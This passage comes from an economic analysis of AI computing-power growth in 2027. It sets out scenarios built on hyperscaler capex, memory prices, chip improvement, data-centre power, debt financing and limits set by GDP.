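Forecasters have thus underestimated nominal spending by more than they underestimated computing power. If they now raised their forecasts of computing power in proportion to the extra spending, the new forecasts would probably be too high.

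### Three scenarios for 2027

TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. From $957 billion in 2026, that gives about $1.53 trillion. To convert it into computing power, one can split performance per dollar into the price of equipment and the improvement in its design:

growth in computing power = growth in nominal capex ÷ change in the price of the same equipment × improvement in chips

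The scenarios below assume that memory makes up 30% of capex in 2026 and that only its price changes. They also assume that chips offer 45% more performance for the same money at constant memory prices, in line with the trend up to 2025.

TrendForce's own price assumption has to come from its August forecast, in which capex grew by 50% and memory's share rose from 47% to 68%. Spending on memory would then increase by a factor of 0.68 × 1.5 ÷ 0.47 = 2.17. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory to grow by 27%, so the average price would rise by about 70%:

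2.17 ÷ 1.27 = 1.71

At a 30% share, this makes the same equipment 21% more expensive (0.30 × 1.7 + 0.70 = 1.21).

| Average memory price in 2027 | Price of the same equipment | Equipment bought | Computing power bought | Computing power if memory is 47% of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | No change | +60% | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Up 70%, as TrendForce expects | +21% | +32% | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
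| Down 30% | −9% | +76% | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |

Assuming that average prices stay level in 2027 is more optimistic than it sounds. Server DRAM ended 2026 about 21% above its average for the year, so its price would have to fall soon for the 2027 average to be no higher. For that average to be 30% lower, the price would have to be about 42% below its late-2026 level over the year as a whole.

The middle row also fits the expected supply best, since it has companies buying 32% more memory, close to the 27% increase in supply that TrendForce expects. Manufacturers would have to supply 60% more if prices stayed level and 76% more if prices fell, and they are unlikely to do either in 2027. Prices could still fall in a weaker market, but then companies would probably be cutting their budgets too.

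Even in the middle row, each unit of memory must support 45% more computing power than in 2026. But Nvidia's last upgrade increased memory slightly more than computing speed. According to Epoch AI, a GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit computing speed than a GB200 rack and 54% more memory.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the case with level memory prices, which gives 2.3-fold growth, and changes one assumption at a time.

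| Assumption | Range | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nominal capex | 50% to 140% | 2.2- to 3.5-fold |
| Improvement in chips | 3% to 86% | 1.6- to 3.0-fold |
| Change in memory prices | +70% to −30% | 1.9- to 2.5-fold |
| Rate of improvement adjusted for inflation by mistake | 49% instead of 45% | 2.4-fold |

The 140% is the growth that would result if spending exceeded the 60% forecast by the same proportion as in 2026. Analysts' average forecast for that year's AI capex rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Another error of that size would have a larger effect than everything else in the table. But suppliers could not deliver that much extra equipment in a year, so much of the money would go on higher prices.

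Forecasts of how much computing power companies receive therefore depend most on the assumed rate of chip improvement. The low end of the range in the table is the rate up to mid-2024, in current dollars, and the high end is the rate in 2025, when buyers switched to Blackwell. The next such change depends on Nvidia's Rubin generation. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin chips but had recorded no sales by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

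Dean projected that a Rubin chip would be 2.4 times as fast as a B200. If it cost 1.6 times as much, it would offer 50% more performance per dollar. The average buyer would gain less in the first year. If half of 2027 spending went on Rubin and the rest on chips no better than those of 2026, average performance per dollar would rise by 25%, and growth in the middle scenario would fall from 1.9-fold to about 1.7-fold. A faster switch to Rubin, or better chips from Google and Amazon, would raise growth again.

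Slower growth in sales would take time to show in the total. If sales reached 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and grew 1.9-fold in 2027, the total would rise from 53 million to about 116 million, or 2.2-fold. If sales grew 2.5-fold instead, the total would rise 2.6-fold. Both totals exceed Dean's figure of 100 million for the end of 2027.

### Budgets or counts of machines

These results may mean that expensive components are slowing the growth of computing power. In 2025 spending on chips bought much more computing power per dollar than the year before, but capex in 2026 seems to have bought only 20–35% more. Forecasts that extrapolate from budgets using the 2025 rate will be too high. If so, headlines about doubling capex exaggerate the boom, and RBC was right to warn in February that memory prices were hiding a slowdown.

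The other reading is that forecasts should start not from dollars but from chips, wafers and gigawatts, which analysts can count without a price index. Dean starts from factory output, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates how large a training run physical supplies would allow, but not whether anyone will pay for it. If factories can make only a certain number of chips, a higher price changes who gets the money and who gets the chips, but not how many chips are made.

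This argument assumes that companies plan their purchases in machines and adjust their budgets to the price. TrendForce's 60% may already include the expected rise in memory prices. In that case, the companies plan to buy 32% more equipment, and computing power grows 1.9-fold in all three scenarios. Only the bill changes. If memory prices fell by 30%, nominal capex would rise by 20% instead of 60%:

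1.32 × 0.91 = 1.20

Investors would see a sharp slowdown in spending with no loss of computing power.

The second reading is more convincing for 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and forecasts that the shortage will last through that year. Large sites also take about two years to build, so companies have already chosen most of the sites they will open in 2027.

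But counts of chips also depend partly on prices, because Epoch AI estimates chip sales partly from the makers' revenue. In its January data, the price of a B200 is $37,000 in every quarter. At that price, $10 billion of revenue implies about 270,000 chips. If the true price had risen by 20%, Nvidia would have sold only 225,000, and the count would be 20% too high, which is the same error that an outdated price causes in a deflator.

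Electricity is a better check because a gigawatt doesn't change with the price of memory. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power and finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Forecasts based on power still need a kind of quality adjustment, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI's data-centre power grew 3.2-fold in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power grew about 4.2-fold.

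### Cash flow and borrowing

Forecasters who count chips still need the nominal spending figure, because it measures what companies have to pay. If memory costs 70% more in 2027, repeating the nine cloud companies' 2026 purchases would cost about $200 billion more (0.21 × $957 billion) without adding any computing power.

For several years the hyperscalers could pay for capex from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI compared the two for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex paid in cash grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, so the trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026. A year after the crossing, capex would be

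1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38

times cash flow, and the companies would need to find more than a quarter of it elsewhere.

On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow by June 2026, and Amazon's capex was about equal to its operating cash flow. Capex would overtake operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027, at Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and at Microsoft a year later. These dates are extrapolations and do not allow for revenue that the new data centres may bring in. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though operating cash flow grew by 30%.

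A company can keep spending more than its cash flow, but its growth then depends increasingly on what lenders and shareholders will accept. All five companies remained profitable, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold bonds.

AI labs depend on lenders even more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, most of it arranged when the company's yearly revenue was much smaller than the debt. About $34.5 billion of it finances a separate company that buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest a year, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays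 8.5%.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. The deal supports only the narrower conclusion that lenders will provide large sums when a strong supplier shares the risk. Broadcom and Google can't share the risk on an unlimited amount of debt. Since then, AI shares have fallen sharply and interest rates have risen, so the next deal may cost more.

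Executives on a panel organised by The Information discussed the opposite view, that capital rather than computing hardware is becoming the main limit. The article combines an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030 to get a total of nearly $7 trillion. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates, the same capacity would cost about $5.9 trillion. The panellists' companies rent out AI chips and have to raise money to buy them, so they face this limit earlier than Microsoft does.

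Debt is also fixed in nominal dollars, while the equipment behind it loses value. General inflation makes repayment slightly easier. But if the price of AI services falls faster than customers increase their use, there is less revenue to repay the same debt. A lender therefore needs a forecast of Anthropic's revenue in dollars, not just of how many questions its models will answer.

### The limit set by the size of the economy

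Over a longer period, the share of GDP matters more than cash flow or component prices. TrendForce's forecast of $1.53 trillion for 2027 would equal about 4.5% of US GDP if the economy grew by 5% in nominal terms. Some of that money will go to other countries, and four of the nine companies are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, customs records suggest that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If spending followed the same pattern, the American part would be about 3.2% of GDP, below the railways' 5.5% in 1871.

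Fourfold growth a year, OpenAI's recent pace, would soon become impossible for the industry as a whole. With performance per dollar rising 1.45-fold, spending would have to grow by a factor of

4 ÷ 1.45 = 2.8

every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $7.6 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of everything the world produces. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to commit sums approaching that scale while the returns remain so uncertain. AI would first have to make the economy itself grow much faster.

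A limit on spending would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it. If nominal capex stayed flat after 2027 and chips kept improving at the 45% rate, companies would still buy 45% more computing power in 2028 than in 2027. In the scenario with rising memory prices, the world's total computing power would grow about 1.8-fold in 2028, compared with 2.2-fold in 2027.
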